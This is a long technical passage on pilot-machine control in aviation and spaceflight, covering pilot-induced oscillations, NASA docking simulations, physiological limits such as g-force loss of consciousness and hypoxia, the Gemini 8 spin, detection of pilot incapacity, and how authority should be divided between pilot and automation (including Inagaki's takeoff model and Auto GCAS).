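In the crossover model, a pilot's corrections produce growing swings when *ω* × *T* exceeds π/2, where *ω* is the crossover frequency and *T* is the delay. A pilot working at 2 rad/s with a delay of 0.3 s is safe, because the product is only 0.6. If a fault raises the delay to 0.8 s, the product becomes 1.6 and the swings start to grow, even though the pilot is flying exactly as before. A pilot can also cross the limit without any fault by correcting too hard, which is tempting close to a runway or a docking port.

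*Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior* (McRuer, 1995) surveyed well-known cases and found that the main sources of severe oscillations included excessive lag in the aircraft, a response too strong or too weak for the pilot's inputs, and sudden changes in how the pilot or the aircraft behaved. A transfer of control can cause such a change, because a pilot who was only watching has to start steering the vehicle without having recently felt how it responds.

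The Space Shuttle oscillated in both pitch and roll on the fifth free flight of its 1977 landing tests, after four flights without trouble. Engineers later studied the role of delay in a simulator by varying the lag between stick and response while two astronauts, two research pilots and a simulation engineer tried to track another aircraft. Oscillations occurred when the added lag was close to that of the Shuttle in the landing tests. They became more frequent with more lag and disappeared with less. The group was small, but because the engineers changed the delay on purpose, the experiment is better evidence of the delay's effect than the flight alone.

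A filter that weakens rapid stick movements can prevent an oscillation by lowering the crossover frequency. But it also weakens rapid corrections the pilot needs to make, and some filters add lag. The Shuttle's filter did not prevent a second oscillation. Sim and colleagues report that engineers had to readjust the strength of the system's response to cope with ground effect, the change in lift close to the runway.

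A pilot can often end an oscillation by letting go of the stick, which in the model reduces the crossover frequency to zero. This works only if the vehicle is stable by itself. In an unstable vehicle, the pilot has to keep making gentle corrections.

### Commanding the path instead of the surfaces

A designer can also change what the pilot's stick controls. Traditionally, a pilot landing on an aircraft carrier adjusts both stick and throttle to hold a narrow glide path down to a moving deck. The aircraft's path changes only after its attitude, lift or thrust has changed, so the pilot has to anticipate and constantly make small corrections all the way down.

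The US Navy developed software called Magic Carpet to simplify carrier landings for pilots of its F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters. The version for regular service is called Precision Landing Mode. The pilot uses the stick to command a steeper or shallower flight path, and the computer moves the control surfaces and adjusts the thrust to produce it. When the pilot centres the stick, the aircraft holds its path, so pilots need far fewer corrections during the approach.

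The crossover model helps to explain why. The computer handles the fastest part of the loop, with much less delay than a person, and leaves the pilot with something closer to a vehicle that goes where they point it. In the laboratory, the instructor pilot's delay was 0.14 s with a marker that moved that way and 0.43 s with one he had to anticipate. If nothing else added lag, the limit on his crossover frequency would have been about 11 rad/s with the first marker and under 4 rad/s with the second.

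In this form of shared control, the pilot still judges whether the aircraft is on the right path and can abandon the landing. It suits a pilot who can see the error but cannot correct it quickly enough. It does little for a pilot who cannot see the error and nothing for one who is unconscious. Fewer corrections mainly indicate lower workload, so a designer would still have to measure where the aircraft touched down.

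### Docking by hand in a simulator

Docking is a useful test of this idea because it demands precision at very low speed. Mueller, Bilimoria and Frost's *Handling Qualities Evaluation for Spacecraft Docking in Low Earth Orbit* describes an experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center in late 2007. Ten current or retired pilot astronauts and four NASA test pilots flew a simulated capsule, modelled on the design that became Orion, over the last 3 m to the space station. The capsule closed at 3 cm per second, so each run lasted about 100 seconds. It began 1.3 m off the centre line, which the pilot had to correct, while an automatic system held its attitude. The pilots had a picture from a camera in the capsule's docking port and, unlike Tsibliev, displays of range and closing rate.

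The researchers varied how much a sideways push also turned the ship. If the thrusters are not in line with the centre of mass, a push to the left moves the ship left but also swings its nose to the right. Because the camera is on the nose, the ship may at first appear to move the wrong way, until the attitude control corrects the turn. They tested the ship with none of this coupling, with half the amount in the planned design, and with the full amount.

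Pilots rated each version on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. Ratings grouped as Level 1 mean the vehicle is satisfactory as it is, and those grouped as Level 2 mean the pilot can do the job but has to work too hard to make up for the vehicle's faults. Nearly all the ratings were Level 1 without coupling, but they were mainly Level 2 with full coupling.

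The capsule docked within 3.8 cm of the centre line in 94% of the 439 runs and was never more than 8.1 cm off, within the docking standard's 10 cm limit. Pilots had more trouble with rotation. The turning rate at contact was within the desired 0.05° per second in 85% of runs, but exceeded the looser limit of 0.15° per second in 2%. Pilots learned to leave the controls alone for the last five seconds, when the capsule had only about 15 cm to go, so that a late push would not set it turning. This fit their training, which taught them to make few inputs and, if in doubt, to sit back and watch.

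The pilots worked hard to keep their errors small. Some gave Cooper-Harper ratings as bad as 8, and some workload scores approached 90 out of 100. Most of the mental work went into telling sideways movement from rotation in the camera picture, which Tsibliev had also struggled to do. A designer who looked only at the errors at contact could easily have missed that some pilots were close to their limits and would have had little attention to spare for a second problem.

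Mueller and colleagues also compared four ways of turning a movement of the hand controller into thrust:

- Single pulses: each push of the controller changed the ship's speed by 3 mm per second.
- Continuous thrust: the jets fired for as long as the pilot held the controller over.
- Proportional speed command: the pilot set a sideways speed by how far they moved the controller, and the computer held the ship's position when they let go.
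- Fixed speed command: this worked in the same way, but with a single speed of 3 cm per second.

The two speed commands are the nearest equivalent to the carrier-landing software, because the pilot chooses the motion and the computer works out the thrust. They did not produce the same benefit. With half the planned coupling, only about a quarter of pilots gave the single pulses a Level 2 rating, against about 70% for each of the other three systems. The speed commands also used far more propellant, and many pilots said they rated them lower for that reason. Familiarity probably affected the ratings too, since the Shuttle used a similar pulse system and every astronaut who had trained to dock it preferred the pulses.

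A human delay of a few tenths of a second hardly matters in a docking that takes 100 seconds, so reaction speed was not these pilots' main difficulty. Using a computer to shorten the control loop would help them little, and would not stop the nose from swinging the wrong way.

Changing the control power, the thrust of each jet, made no clear difference either. The researchers tried 50%, 100%, 150% and 200% of the planned thrust with the proportional speed command. The planned thrust seemed to give the worst results, but pilots had always flown it first, when they had the least practice. Offsets at contact were slightly smaller with stronger jets, but the total difference was about 4 mm and was not statistically significant.

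*Handling Qualities Evaluation of Pilot Tools for Spacecraft Docking in Earth Orbit* (Bilimoria, Mueller and Frost, 2009) reports a follow-up experiment that dealt with the coupling directly. Twelve pilots, ten of them current or retired astronauts, flew 617 runs in the same simulator and tried three additions to the camera picture. A box around the cross-hairs showed how far the ship could turn before the attitude jets would fire. A flight-path marker showed where the ship would make contact on its current course. Red guidance dots showed how many pulses to make and in which direction. The guidance aimed to remove the sideways error before the last metre or so, and after that it corrected only for drift.

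The fourth aid, feed-forward control, changed how the ship responded rather than what the pilot saw. An ordinary attitude control corrects the ship only after it has turned too far. A feed-forward system estimates how much a sideways push will turn the ship and fires other jets at the same moment to cancel most of the turn. The pilot uses the controller as before, but the ship behaves as if it had very little coupling.

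With no aids beyond the usual cross-hairs, about 40% of pilots gave the ship a Level 1 rating. The additions to the picture improved the ratings, separately and together, but not enough to make them reliably Level 1. With feed-forward control, which removed the unwanted rotation, virtually all the ratings were Level 1, and the ship used no more propellant. This helped more than even the guidance cues, which worked out the right pulses for the pilot. For ships without feed-forward control, a tighter attitude hold, which corrected the ship after it turned 0.25° instead of 0.5°, also improved the ratings without using more propellant.

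Pilots gave similar ratings whether they began close to the centre line or well off it. Bilimoria and colleagues conclude that the fine corrections needed to stay lined up accounted for most of the difficulty. If so, a designer trying to relieve the pilot should first automate the small corrections near the end, and can leave the larger, earlier ones to the pilot.

These conditions were favourable because the pilots were healthy, they knew when each run would begin, and nothing failed. The station also kept perfectly still in both experiments. Later tests of preliminary Orion designs at NASA's Johnson Space Center included a swaying target. Ten pilots flew the last 6 m, and about 90% of their ratings were Level 1 whether the target was steady or moving. A well-designed ship can therefore let a pilot handle some target movement by hand, as long as the pilot is fit to fly and the movement is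 slow enough to follow.

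## Bodily limits: acceleration, rotation and loss of oxygen

The pilots in NASA's docking simulators stayed healthy throughout, but in a real emergency the event that creates the danger can also disable the pilot. Hard acceleration, a fast spin and a loss of cabin pressure can each disable a pilot in a different way, and they leave different amounts of time to respond.

### Acceleration

In a tight turn or a pull-up, an aircraft presses its pilot down into the seat. At 5 g, everything in the pilot's body weighs five times as much as usual, including the blood that the heart pumps up to the head. The heart has to support a column of blood about 30 cm high to reach the eyes. At 1 g that takes about 23 mmHg (the unit doctors use for blood pressure), and the figure rises in proportion to the acceleration:

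pressure at the eyes ≈ pressure at the heart − 23 × acceleration in g

If the heart's peak pressure is 120 mmHg, the peak pressure at head height falls to zero at just over 5 g. Vision fails sooner, because blood entering the eye must overcome the fluid pressure inside it, which is about 15 mmHg. On these figures, the retina loses its blood supply at about 4.6 g.

This is why the effects come in stages. Peripheral vision goes first, often at 3 to 4 g in a relaxed person. Next comes what pilots call blackout, when they cannot see at all but can still hear and think. Loss of consciousness follows. Wearing an inflatable g-suit and tensing the muscles hard both raise all these thresholds.

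Whinnery and Forster (2013), in *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve*, analysed 888 episodes in which healthy people passed out in American military centrifuges. The time it took depended mainly on how fast the acceleration built up:

| Build-up of acceleration | Average time to unconsciousness | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g per second or faster | 9 s | 5 to 20 s |
| 0.2 to 1 g per second | 14 s | 6 to 32 s |
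| Less than 0.2 g per second | 74 s | 36 to 106 s |

The brain can work for a few seconds after its blood supply fails, and nobody in the data passed out in less than 5 s. Once acceleration was increasing by more than 1 g per second, a faster increase made no clear difference to how soon people passed out. The pilot's vision usually fades as a warning when acceleration builds slowly, but there may be no warning when it builds quickly.

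In the slow runs, people passed out at 7.3 g on average. Whinnery and Forster put the lower limit of tolerance at 4.7 g, two standard deviations below that average. Designers shouldn't treat 4.7 g as safe, because a few people passed out below 4 g. The data also mix people who had no protection with people who had g-suits or were straining.

Recovery takes about as long as a fast loss of consciousness. In *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve*, Whinnery, Forster and Rogers (2014) found that people were unconscious for 10.4 s on average and 38 s at most. The average was 8.3 s when the acceleration fell quickly and nearly 14 s when it fell slowly. An aircraft diving at 30° and 250 m/s loses about 1,300 m of height in 10.4 s. These times exclude the confusion that follows waking, so the pilot needs longer to become useful. Centrifuge operators stopped each run as soon as they saw the person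 pass out, but in an aircraft the acceleration may continue.

The direction of the force matters as much as its strength. When the force runs from chest to back, the heart and brain are at nearly the same level, so blood loses much less pressure between them. The crew of Gemini 8, an American two-man capsule, experienced a peak of 6 g during reentry in March 1966. According to NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII* (1966), they had no difficulty breathing or controlling the spacecraft. Force from feet to head drives blood into the head, and people tolerate only about 2 or 3 g in that direction.

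### Loss of cabin pressure

At 35,000 ft, air pressure is about a quarter of its value at sea level. The air still contains 21% oxygen, but the pressure is too low to drive enough of it into the blood. At even higher altitudes, oxygen passes out of the blood and back into the lungs.

The time of useful consciousness is how long a person can still perform operational tasks effectively and safely. It ends well before the person passes out. Webster and Reynolds (1946), in *Time of Consciousness During Exposure to Various Pressure Altitudes*, gave both this time and the time to unconsciousness for people breathing air. The table compares their figures for the US Navy with later estimates. The later estimate for 25,000 ft comes from *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation*, and the others are averages from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted by the Flight Safety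 Foundation.

| Altitude | Useful consciousness (1946) | Unconscious after (1946) | Useful consciousness (later estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ft | 198 s | 483 s | 3 to 5 min |
| 30,000 ft | 73 s | 167 s | – |
| 35,000 ft | 43 s | 92 s | 30 to 60 s |
| 40,000 ft | – | – | 15 to 20 s |
| 45,000 ft | – | – | 9 to 12 s |
| 55,000 ft | 17 s | 27 s | – |

The figures are not fully consistent, as the Navy allowed more time at 55,000 ft than the FAA does at 45,000 ft. This is possibly because researchers have used very different tests to decide when useful consciousness ends, including sorting cards, adding two-digit numbers and handwriting. *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* questions whether such tests show how long a pilot has to recognise the problem and carry out an emergency procedure. The FAA warns that decisions and actions begin to suffer almost immediately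 after a rapid loss of pressure.

People also differ widely in how long they tolerate low oxygen. *Oxygen Saturation Curve Analysis in 2298 Hypoxia Awareness Training Tests* sorted military aircrew into four groups by how long they lasted in a low-pressure chamber. The shortest-lasting group averaged 106 s and the longest-lasting group averaged 275 s, although the groups' average ages were almost the same.

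A pilot who gets an oxygen mask on in time can keep flying. A pilot without one may not be able to descend fast enough, even by starting immediately. At 6,000 ft per minute, an airliner takes about four minutes to get from 35,000 ft to 10,000 ft, and the pilot would probably lose the ability to fly it within the first minute or so.

Lack of oxygen also dulls the judgement a pilot needs to notice it. Training helps people recognise their own symptoms. *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* cites a US Air Force analysis of 656 in-flight incidents, in which 3.8% of aircrew with chamber training lost consciousness, against 94% of those without. Training probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Only 50 people were untrained, and untrained people who stayed conscious may not have been recorded.

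### Rotation

A spin can disable a pilot even when the forces are too weak to drain blood from the head. Each inner ear contains three fluid-filled loops, the semicircular canals, set roughly at right angles. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends a small jelly-like flap, which the brain interprets as rotation. In a steady spin the fluid catches up and the flap straightens, so the sensation fades although the spin continues. A simple model is:

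rotation felt = true rotation × e^(−t/τ)

Here *t* is the time since the spin began and *τ* is typically 10 to 20 s. If *τ* is 15 s, a pilot who has been turning at 100° per second for 30 s feels a turn of only about 14° per second. If the spin then stops suddenly, the fluid keeps moving and the pilot feels a turn of about 86° per second the other way. A pilot who corrected for that sensation would restart the original spin.

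Moving the head during a spin makes disorientation worse because it takes one semicircular canal out of the plane of the spin and brings another into it. The pilot then feels a tumble in a direction the vehicle isn't turning.

The canals also control a reflex that normally keeps the view steady by turning the eyes against the movement of the head. In a spinning cockpit, the instruments turn with the pilot, so the reflex pulls the eyes away from them. The dials can blur just when the pilot's sense of direction is least reliable.

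### Gemini 8

Gemini 8 is a rare case of astronauts having to diagnose a fault while spinning. On 16 March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking in orbit, with an uncrewed target vehicle called Agena. About 27 minutes later, the joined vehicles began to roll and yaw. It was dark outside, and the astronauts noticed the motion only from their instruments.

The crew blamed the Agena because they had neither seen nor heard their own thrusters firing, and the switches for those thrusters were off. They shut down the Agena's attitude control and used Gemini's thrusters to almost stop the rotation, but it started again when Armstrong released the hand controller. They then saw exhaust from an Agena thruster while they believed its control system was off, which fitted their theory.

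Other evidence suggested that the fault was in Gemini. NASA recounts that Armstrong noticed its thruster propellant had fallen below 30%. The crew tried the backup control electronics without success, then started to shut down the whole system to find the fault, but gave up because they were turning too fast. They were also out of contact with the ground.

The crew decided to separate from the Agena. Scott first returned it to ground control, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Gemini VIII's Near Disaster* (2021). The crew waited until the rotation was slow enough for the vehicles to part without colliding, then undocked and backed away at about 0.9 m/s.

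Gemini was now much lighter, and its spin increased faster. The mission report gives a peak roll rate of about 300° per second, while a later NASA account says the rate approached and may have exceeded one revolution per second. The hand controller seemed not to work, probably because some circuit breakers were open. Armstrong switched off the main thruster system and stopped the spin with the separate reentry thrusters. The crew then found that thruster number 8 had stuck open. Engineers later traced the fault to a short circuit.

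At a spin rate of 300° per second, the acceleration 36 cm from the axis is about 1 g. The mission report estimated the force on the astronauts at less than 2 g, mostly sideways, well below the level that usually makes people pass out in a centrifuge. The astronauts reported no nausea, pain or eye discomfort, though later accounts describe blurred vision. They said they were never disoriented, but they felt disorientation beginning when they leaned forward and twisted to see the overhead circuit breakers. They learned to keep their heads against the headrests and turn only slightly. After sunrise, seeing the horizon go round also helped.

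Smithsonian Magazine writes that the Gemini 8 crew were in danger of losing consciousness. That may be true, since the spin was still accelerating, but the medical record suggests they were not yet close to losing consciousness when Armstrong stopped the spin.

The recovery left less than half the reentry thrusters' fuel, according to the mission report, and later accounts say that three-quarters had gone. Mission rules required an immediate return, so the planned three-day flight ended in under 11 hours, before Scott could make his spacewalk. The crew came down in the western Pacific and spent three hours seasick in a hot capsule before a destroyer picked them up.

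### What a machine could have done

A machine could probably have limited the spin without working out its cause. The mission report recommended that after any unexplained rotation, crews should, if circumstances permit, cut all power to the control system before looking for the fault. It also recommended that spacecraft be designed to make this easy. Gemini already had instruments that measured its rotation, so a simple automatic switch might have been able to cut the power even in 1966.

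Cutting the power would have kept the spin from getting faster, but the vehicles would have kept spinning because there is no air in orbit to slow them. The Agena's control system might then have steadied both vehicles. Such a switch would also be risky, because a ship that loses its thrusters in the last metre of a docking can't back away.

A modern computer could also look for the cause by comparing the rotation its commands should have produced with the rotation it measured. A stuck thruster pushes in a known direction, so a few seconds of data might be enough to tell Gemini's number 8 thruster from one on the Agena. To let the computer shut off a stuck thruster, each thruster would need a separate valve or power switch. The crew of Gemini 8 could not turn off single thrusters, and a short circuit like theirs can hold a valve open whatever the computer commands.

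The astronauts made decisions that a computer could have made only if someone had foreseen the situation. They kept the Agena usable, chose a safe moment to separate, and used fuel reserved for reentry to stop the spin. They were weaker at diagnosis, because it required them to watch the instruments, reach the switches and test one explanation after another, and the spin made each of these harder.

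Both men stayed conscious, so a machine that waited for signs of incapacity would not have acted. The roll rate gave an earlier warning because it showed that the crew were approaching a limit.

### Detecting an incapacitated pilot

Designers know some limits before a flight. For example, people respond too slowly to control certain vehicles, and a pilot without oxygen at 45,000 ft can function for about ten seconds. In these cases, designers can decide in advance to assign the task to a machine, or what will trigger the machine to take over. But they cannot know when a pilot will have a heart attack or pass out in a turn, so the machine has to detect these events when they happen.

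| Signal | What can cause a false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No movement of the controls | A healthy pilot watching the autopilot | An unconscious pilot slumped against the stick |
| No answer to a prompt | A busy pilot or a missed message | A confused pilot who can still press a button |
| Low cabin pressure | A pilot already breathing from a mask | Anything unrelated to pressure |
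| Body sensors | A loose sensor or unusual but harmless readings | A condition they do not measure |

Prompts are also a slow way to detect unconsciousness. If the machine prompts the pilot every five minutes and allows 30 seconds for an answer, the pilot could be unconscious for up to five and a half minutes before the machine reacts. That delay may be acceptable in cruise, but it makes prompts useless in a dive. Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls a fighter away from the ground, avoids the delay by responding to the aircraft's path instead of the pilot's condition.

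Cabin pressure readings warn of the danger before the pilot is incapacitated, while blood oxygen shows more directly how the pilot is coping. In the 2,298 chamber tests, the four groups lasted for very different times, but average oxygen saturation at the end was 72 to 73% in every group. Saturation may therefore be a better guide than elapsed time. But individual readings varied by about five percentage points either side of the average, so an alarm set at 73% would come too late for many people. The sensors also become less reliable at very low saturation.

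Under one proposal for airline flights, one pilot would fly during cruise while the other slept. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), examines ways to detect incapacity on such flights. *Aeromedical Concerns With Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) warns that the sensors and algorithms needed for this either do not exist or are not reliable enough. EASA's research project also found that current cockpit technology could not adequately reduce the risk, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

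Detecting incapacity is difficult partly because it is rare. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and a detector catches 99% of cases but raises a false alarm once every 10,000 hours. In a million hours it would raise about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

Prompting the pilot to respond after each alarm would greatly reduce false alarms. If healthy pilots answered 99% of the time and incapacitated pilots never did, about one false alarm would remain for each true one. However, waiting for an answer would take time.

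How probable incapacity must be before the machine acts depends on what it will do next. If a mistaken takeover does harm *F* and a missed incapacity does harm *M*, the machine should act when the probability of incapacity is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). Levelling the wings does little harm if the pilot is well, so a machine might do it on the first alarm. A system like Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aeroplane by itself, would need stronger evidence before starting an unplanned landing. A mistaken takeover could turn a normal flight into an emergency, and after several false alarms a pilot might switch the system off.

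## Who decides that the machine takes over

Designers have to decide who or what has the authority to order a change of control once a pilot is in trouble. In most cockpits the pilot has that authority, and an autopilot flies only after somebody switches it on. A few emergency systems take control by themselves but let the pilot cancel.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, argued that pilots must remain in command of the automation because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. The human-factors researcher David Woods had defended a similar principle two years earlier. In the strict form that Inagaki describes, the operator has final authority, and only the operator may change who does what, and when. Under that rule, a machine could operate at level 5 on the scale of automation at most, where it acts only with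 a person's approval.

The argument from responsibility is still current. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett points out that a person who hands work to a machine remains responsible for a safe outcome. It seems unfair to blame pilots for something a machine did against their wishes. Laws can also be based on the assumption that a person is in control. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) cites the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to be able to perform every necessary manoeuvre at all times.

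Another argument is that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen during a system's life. Inagaki (2005) writes in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that operators in effect finish the design by dealing with situations the engineers missed. The crew of Gemini 8 did this when they stopped their spin with thrusters meant for reentry.

Computers also fail, whether from broken hardware, faulty software or bad data. If a computer can take control under its own rules, the operator has to keep checking that it isn't about to do so by mistake. This checking adds to the workload that the automation was supposed to reduce.

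In 1994, an Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya after its pilot and autopilot worked against each other. During the final approach, the pilot accidentally selected a go-around, which makes the autopilot abandon the landing and climb. He knew this mode was on but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it, and tried to push the nose down and land anyway. The autopilot corrected for his push as a disturbance, using the stabiliser, a larger control surface on the tail. He pushed harder, the autopilot kept correcting, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

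The Nagoya pilot in principle had final authority throughout, since the autopilot was carrying out a command he had given and could have cancelled, but he did not manage to cancel it in time. Pilots can use their authority in an emergency only if the override is simple and matches what they would do instinctively.

### When the pilot has no time to ask

William Rouse, an American systems engineer, objected to the principle in 1988. He argued that people who most need help usually have little attention left to ask for it, and that anyone with enough spare capacity to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without one. He concluded that in some cases the aid should start by itself.

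Rouse's objection is decisive when the pilot has passed out, but much weaker when there is plenty of time. Sergey Kud-Sverchkov knew two days ahead that he would have to dock Progress MS-33 by hand, so letting a computer make that choice would have gained nothing.

Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether the person or the computer should decide when to automate a task. Inagaki reviews several experiments in which people did several tasks at once, including tracking a moving target. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that participants managed resources more efficiently when they could choose when to automate the tracking. Harris and colleagues (1994) found that it could be better for the computer to choose if the workload might change suddenly or unexpectedly. In an earlier study by the same group, tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed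 to. People may therefore be good at choosing when to get help in normal conditions but worse at it in an emergency.

One compromise is for the operator to give permission in advance. Inagaki suggests that a machine may act without an order if the operator has already approved that kind of life-saving action. Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships, works in a similar way. In one mode, it prepares a weapon but a person has to press the fire button. In another, it fires without waiting for anyone, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. By selecting that mode, crews approve the firing early, while they still have time to think.

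A machine can also complete an action that the pilot has begun. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali in Colombia when its ground proximity alarm sounded. The pilot immediately pulled up and applied full thrust, but the speed brakes, panels on the wings that increase drag, were still extended from the descent. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. This would hardly have threatened the pilot's authority, since a pilot would almost never want full thrust and speed brakes together.

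### An engine failure on the runway

Inagaki tested the principle of final authority mathematically, using an engine failure during the takeoff run. The crew must either reject the takeoff and brake, or take off with one engine out and then make an emergency landing. They should brake below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and continue at or above it. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. It is the highest speed at which the crew can start to brake and still stop on the runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can continue without the engine and be 35 ft up by the end of the runway.

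This rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, so the pilot may misread a correct alert or be unable to tell whether it is correct.

*Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998), a volume of conference papers, includes Inagaki's account of the model and some statistics on rejected takeoffs from the time. Crews rejected about one takeoff in 3,000, and about one rejected takeoff in 1,000 ended in an overrun, or roughly one overrun in three million takeoffs. In 58% of the overruns, the crew had rejected the takeoff above V1. Crews could have avoided 80% of all the overruns by continuing the takeoff or by braking correctly.

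Inagaki compares the pilot and the computer by their expected loss, which is the sum of the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The computer responds to an alert with almost no delay. The pilot is slower but can recognise some false alerts. If pilots cannot tell whether an alert is true, they can either trust it and assume the engine has failed, or distrust it and assume the engine is working.

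The result depends on the aircraft's speed when the alert comes:

- Well below V1, the pilot should decide. There is plenty of runway left, so a short delay costs little, and the pilot may avoid stopping for a false alert.
- Closer to V1, either the pilot or the computer may have the lower expected loss, depending on the situation.
- Just before V1, when neither could start braking in time, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. The right choice is now always to continue, but a pilot who remembers that the engine failed "before V1" may try to stop.

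In the last case, the model has the computer use its authority only to continue the takeoff. Inagaki remarks that no pilot would accept a computer that rejected a takeoff while they were trying to continue. Pilots who distrusted doubtful alerts did better than those who trusted them at every stage of the model. Inagaki concluded in 2000 that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

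### A numerical illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Inagaki's work. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm at low speed and 5 at high speed, because stopping at high speed is more dangerous and harder on the tyres and brakes. Continuing with a failed engine does 10 units of harm if the alert came well below V1, but only 2 if it came shortly before V1. Braking too late to stop on the runway does 100.

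At low speed, the computer stops for every alert. The pilot recognises 90% of false alerts but wrongly continues after 1% of true ones. Closer to V1, only the computer still has time to stop. The pilot continues 99% of the time and brakes too late in the other 1%. At the last moment, neither has time to stop, so the computer always continues, but the pilot still brakes 1% of the time. The harm from flying with a failed engine is then the same for both, so the last two rows of the table omit it.

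| When the alert comes | Alerts that are true | Computer's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below V1 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Well below V1 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shortly before V1 | 80% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Shortly before V1 | 20% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Too late for either to stop | 80% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Too late for either to stop | 20% | 0 | 1.0 |

The pilot does better in the first two rows and the computer in the last two, however reliable the alerts are. In between, with these values, the computer does better only if more than about 57% of alerts are true.

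The probability of a late braking attempt matters a great deal because the consequences are so severe. If pilots never made that mistake, they would do as well as the computer in the last two rows, and there would be no reason to take the decision away from them. Inagaki's proof shows that no single allocation is best at every speed, but a designer would still need real figures for the probability and severity of each outcome to know at what speed authority should pass from the pilot to the computer.

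### Better displays and traded authority

Before giving the decision to the computer, a designer might try to make it easier for the pilot. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it with little time to spare. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" worked better than the conventional caution. In the model, a "Go" message makes the pilot as good as the computer in the last moments before V1. It doesn't help in the slightly earlier period when only the computer can start braking in time.

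These messages also go out of date quickly. "Abort" may be correct when it appears and dangerously wrong a second later. Inagaki and colleagues suggested showing the pilot how long the advice would remain valid, and argued that such short-lived advice could affect trust in the automation.

The same three researchers also compared better displays with traded authority, in which authority moves between pilot and computer. Inagaki reports that improving the display did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did. His summary gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear. Still, the finding fits the model, because even when a clearer message needs no interpretation, the pilot needs time to read it and move the throttles.

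Inagaki, Moray and Itoh, whose study Scerbo and Mouloua include in the same paper, found a similar pattern in a different task. Thirty students ran a simulated heating plant and dealt with leaking and broken pipes. In one mode, the computer could only warn them and suggest what to do. In the other, it could also send a repair crew or shut down the plant without being asked. Its warnings were correct 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group.

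The students had far more accidents when the computer could not act by itself. Its actions limited fluid loss better in severe faults, even when its warnings were unreliable. But people handled small faults more efficiently, especially with reliable warnings, and the researchers concluded that people were still needed to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. Students running a simulated plant are very different from pilots in an emergency, but the division is much like the one on the runway, with the computer's speed most valuable when a delay would do serious harm and human judgement most valuable when there was time to use it.

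The researchers also proposed a level 6.5 for the scale of automation, at which the machine announces its action and then carries it out with no chance for a veto. This would avoid surprising the operator without spending time on a veto window, but people may not accept such a system. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, found that participants tended to lose trust in highly but not completely reliable automation when it allowed no intervention. They also lost trust when they disagreed with the automation and it was right. A system could therefore improve safety but be so unpopular that its users switch it off.

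### Auto GCAS: recovery at the last moment

Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, entered service on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters in 2014. It takes control for only a few seconds, in this order:

1. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard straight away. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
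2. While the predicted path clears the ground by a set margin, the system leaves the pilot alone. Symbols on the pilot's display move together as the margin shrinks.
3. When the margin has gone, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot. It remains ready to act again if the pilot has not recovered.
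5. The pilot can override the system at any point.

Inagaki, citing a 1999 report, describes an earlier version that first gave a "pull-up" warning and took over only if the pilot did not respond. He classes its automatic recovery as level 6, although the pilot has extremely little time to veto it.

The height needed for a recovery shows how little time there is. Suppose a fighter is diving at 45° and 250 m/s, and the system pulls out at 5 g. One of those 5 g supports the aircraft's weight, which leaves about 4 g to curve its path upwards. The path is then roughly part of a circle with this radius:

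*r = v²/4g* = 250²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m

The aircraft loses *r* × (1 − cos 45°), or about 470 m, of height during the pull-out. It also loses 250 × sin 45°, or 177 m, for every second before the pull-out starts. A pilot who takes two seconds to respond therefore needs about 820 m of height. One who is unconscious for ten seconds, about the average in the centrifuge tests, needs more than 2,200 m. If the aircraft is upside down, the time it takes to roll upright adds to these figures.

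A system could leave more room for error by acting earlier, but it would then interrupt pilots who were flying normally. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose. A pilot who is practising an attack in the same 45° dive and plans to level off 150 m above the ground has to start pulling up at about 620 m. An automatic system that aims to clear the ground by 50 m would act at about 520 m, just over half a second later, so it would not interfere with a pilot who followed the plan. A system set to act at 1,000 m would take over on every practice run.

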